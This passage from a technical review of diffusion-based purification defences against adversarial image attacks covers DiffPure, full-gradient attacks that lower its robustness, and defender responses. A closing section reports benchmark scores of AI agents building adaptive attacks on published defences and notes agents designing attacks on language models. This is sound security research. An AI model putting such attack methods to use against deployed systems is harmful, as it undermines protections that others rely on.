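*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence. It adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, stops well before the picture disappears, and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. The noisy image is

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the defence adds more of it. DiffPure doesn't erase any pixel completely. It buries fine detail throughout the image, including the attacker's changes, and the model then supplies new detail.

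Suppose a = 0.9. Diffusion models usually store brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, so differences are twice as large as on a 0–1 scale. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.1 = 0.32, or about 40 brightness steps, so it easily hides a change of 8 steps to any single value.

The noise hides much less of a perturbation that covers the whole image. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 along the direction of the perturbation, while a perturbation of L2 size s moves the image by 2 × 0.95 × s, or about six standard deviations per unit of L2 size. The average minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10 has an L2 size of 0.17, which amounts to one standard deviation and is easily lost. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 size of 1.74, or ten standard deviations. Noise alone can't erase a change that large, so the outcome depends on what the denoiser does with it. An attacker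 who knows the denoiser can search for changes that it preserves.

More noise helps against attacks but also removes more of the image, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes. *ADBM* (2024) measured this trade-off for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 raised accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 92.4% to 87.9%.

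The detail a generative model adds isn't always right. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compared restored ImageNet photographs with the originals. DiffPure visibly changed the texture of a kiwi fruit, some bread and a strawberry. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 25.5 decibels, a root-mean-square error of about 13.5 brightness steps. By this measure, the restoration changed the image more than an attacker limited to 8 steps could. Chen and Lu's own restorer, a masked autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, scored 34.8 decibels, an error of about 4.6 steps. They tested it only against attackers who ignored the defence, so its better picture quality doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who knew about it.

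Chen and Lu argue that a diffusion model pulls an unfamiliar image towards the pictures it was trained on, even if the classifier could have recognised the image as it was. Unusual colours are a particular problem, as the DiffPure paper also acknowledges.

The images used to train a diffusion model also affect how well it defends against attacks. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on a different dataset, FOOD. Accuracy was 82.8% on normal images and 7.7% under attack, compared with 90.8% and 35.5% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10.

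Diffusion models can also inpaint a chosen region, which is closer to what AEPecker does. *DiffPAD* (2024) applies this to adversarial patches, the printed or pasted regions that Telea's method would tend to refill with their own colours. These patches are sensitive to changes in resolution, so DiffPAD locates them from errors in a diffusion restoration. The same model then fills the whole region from the rest of the picture. Like AEPecker, DiffPAD works only if it finds the right region.

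### From 71% to 43%

DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255 per value. The attack took the defence into account, but its gradients were poor, so the result was weaker evidence than it seemed. An exact gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, each a run of a large network, and storing all the intermediate results needs more memory than a graphics card usually has. The evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient with little memory. *ADBM* notes that later work found this attack to be flawed.

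Gradient checkpointing gets the exact gradient by trading time for memory. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. On the way back, the attacker recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule:

gradient at step t = (gradient at step t − 1) × (derivative of the step from t to t − 1).

The card's memory holds only one step's internal calculations at a time. Du and colleagues found that this took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory in their test once a defence took more than 150 steps.

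They ran PGD for 100 steps on 510 CIFAR-10 images and 50 steps on 100 ImageNet images, averaging over 20 random restorations at each step. They then judged each finished image by its average output over 50 new restorations. The table compares the results with those of weaker tests, either the defence's original evaluation or BPDA, an older shortcut that treats the restoration as if it had done nothing.

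| Defence and limit on the attack | Accuracy in the weaker test | Accuracy with full gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 70.6% (original) | 41.8% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 89.8% (BPDA) | 77.7% |
| Discrete-step diffusion, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 76.5% (BPDA) | 35.5% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50, L∞ 4/255 | 40.9% (original) | 22.0% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, L∞ 4/255 | 44.4% (original) | 34.0% |
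| Energy-based model, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 49.8% (BPDA) | 6.1% |

The first result was 42.8% with an adaptive step size, which is closer to the original test. *ADBM* reports almost the same figure, 42.2%, for DiffPure with 100 noising steps, although the two evaluations used different code. The evidence therefore supports a figure in the low forties much better than the original 70.6%.

BPDA completely defeated pixel deflection in 2018, but DiffPure still had 86.1% accuracy against it in the L∞ test. DiffPure redraws fine detail throughout the image, so BPDA gets poor gradients when it approximates the defence as leaving the image unchanged. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence that a generative restorer is secure.

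The energy-based model in the last row restores an image by taking 1,500 small random steps towards more typical pictures. It comes from *Stochastic Security*, which tested it with BPDA. Du and colleagues retrained the model with smoother internal functions to make its gradients usable. Both figures in the table are for this retrained version.

Judging images by too few random restorations can also distort the results in either direction. When Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and judged each image by a single restoration, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3%. With 50 restorations, it ranged from 55.0% to 58.3%. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed for diffusion defences, had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues reran it and judged the images by 50 restorations, accuracy was 61.6%. They warn against counting an attack on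 an image as successful as soon as one random restoration fails.

The remaining accuracy is high compared with that of earlier restoration defences. Under the same L∞ limit, ME-Net kept 15% accuracy without adversarial training, and Guo and colleagues' pixel dropping kept none under a much smaller L2 limit. DiffPure also kept 77.7% at an L2 size of 0.5, about three times the size of the average minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbation. A stronger attack could still lower these numbers.

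*TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits how different the image looks, instead of the usual L2 or L∞ size of the change. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. Adding and removing noise mostly replaces fine detail, so broad, gradual changes remain, as they do with ordinary inpainting.

### How defenders responded

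*NADD* (2026) shortens the restoration process to 38 steps so that its designers can compute full gradients when they test it. *TARO* adjusts the purification process and reports that it resists DiffBreak substantially better than DiffPure does.

Others trained the restorer specifically to resist attacks. *ADBM* retrains the diffusion model for purification, and so does ADDT, a method from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the restorer using the classifier's loss, which penalises restorations that lead to the wrong label. Training a restorer only to produce good pictures does not favour the details that a classifier needs.

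Their method, like DRAM, adjusts the image to lower a reconstruction error. They tried it with a masked autoencoder and MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also learns to predict hidden patches. The table gives their CIFAR-10 comparison under 200 steps of PGD, with 20 restorations averaged at each step.

| Restorer | Normal images | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 60.8% |
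| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 63.3% |
| ADDT with DiffPure | 89.9% | 55.8% | not given |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.6% | 40.5% | 53.5% |
| Masked autoencoder, tuned with the classifier's loss | 90.1% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
| MaskDiT | 92.0% | 50.6% | 64.5% |
| MaskDiT, tuned with the classifier's loss | 93.1% | 62.1% | 73.6% |

Tuning raised accuracy under attack by 5 to 12 percentage points without lowering accuracy on normal images. The defences used classifiers of different sizes, so small differences between rows mean little. Tuning also requires training the restorer for the classifier's task, whereas part of a restorer's appeal was that a defender could put it in front of any classifier without such training.

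Dou and colleagues also report that the tuned MaskDiT beats adversarial training, but this result relies on AutoAttack, which they explain elsewhere tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion defences. Under AutoAttack, the tuned MaskDiT was 75.8% accurate, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Their stronger attack reduced the tuned MaskDiT's accuracy to 62.1%, slightly below that network. Under the stronger attack, it was also less accurate than adversarial training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (29.9% against 35.7%), and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers (55.9% against 61.9%). Adversarial training used a million extra training images.

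Even 62.1% may be too high. Each repair step uses only the sign of a gradient, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. Differentiating the whole step exactly therefore gives the same gradient as ignoring the repair, apart from the effect of clipping. Ignoring the repair in this way worked badly against DiffPure. It should work better here because the repair can change each value only slightly, but replacing the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass would be a more convincing test. DRAM's repair has the same structure.

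Choosing where to restore made no clear difference in a test from November 2026. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) defends AI agents that read web pages as images. On 60 attacked pages from a web shop, its purifier kept 87.5% accuracy with a mask estimated from the page and 84.2% without one, a difference well within the margin of error. The overall amount of noise accounted for the protection. The attackers in this comparison didn't know about the defence. Two repairs that need less computation did much worse when attackers knew about them. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added Gaussian noise.

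Generative restoration is also slow. Dou and colleagues found that DiffPure took 81.5 seconds to process a batch of 32 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card, or about 2.5 seconds each. If Themis used DiffPure to make its eleven restored copies, checking one photograph would take about 28 seconds.

### Agents that build the attacks

Building an adaptive attack has usually required an expert to study the defence and its code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents could build one on their own. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research code and another 24 from a self-study course, whose designers rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on normal images. The last two rows below come from the version that Carlini,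 Debenedetti and colleagues presented at the ICML conference later in 2025.

| Agent | Research code defeated | Course versions defeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

These scores probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models, although the agents were not tested on image defences.

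A successful attack in the benchmark doesn't always prove that a defence is broken, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings. The threshold also counts a defence as beaten when it still offers some protection. DiffPure would count as beaten, since its 42.8% accuracy under attack is less than half of its 93.3% accuracy on normal images.

The gap between 37% and 87% suggests that much of the difficulty came from untidy research code, not from the defences themselves. Untidy code protects a defence only while few skilled people are available to work through it. As agents take over more of this work, whether a defence such as AEPecker or Themis is independently attacked will depend less on whether an expert finds it interesting.

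Attackers also need computing time, and automation does less to remove that obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a diffusion defence that took two days on two A100 graphics cards, starting from only 64 correctly classified images. Attacking Themis would take little of that time, because its inpainting needs far less computation.
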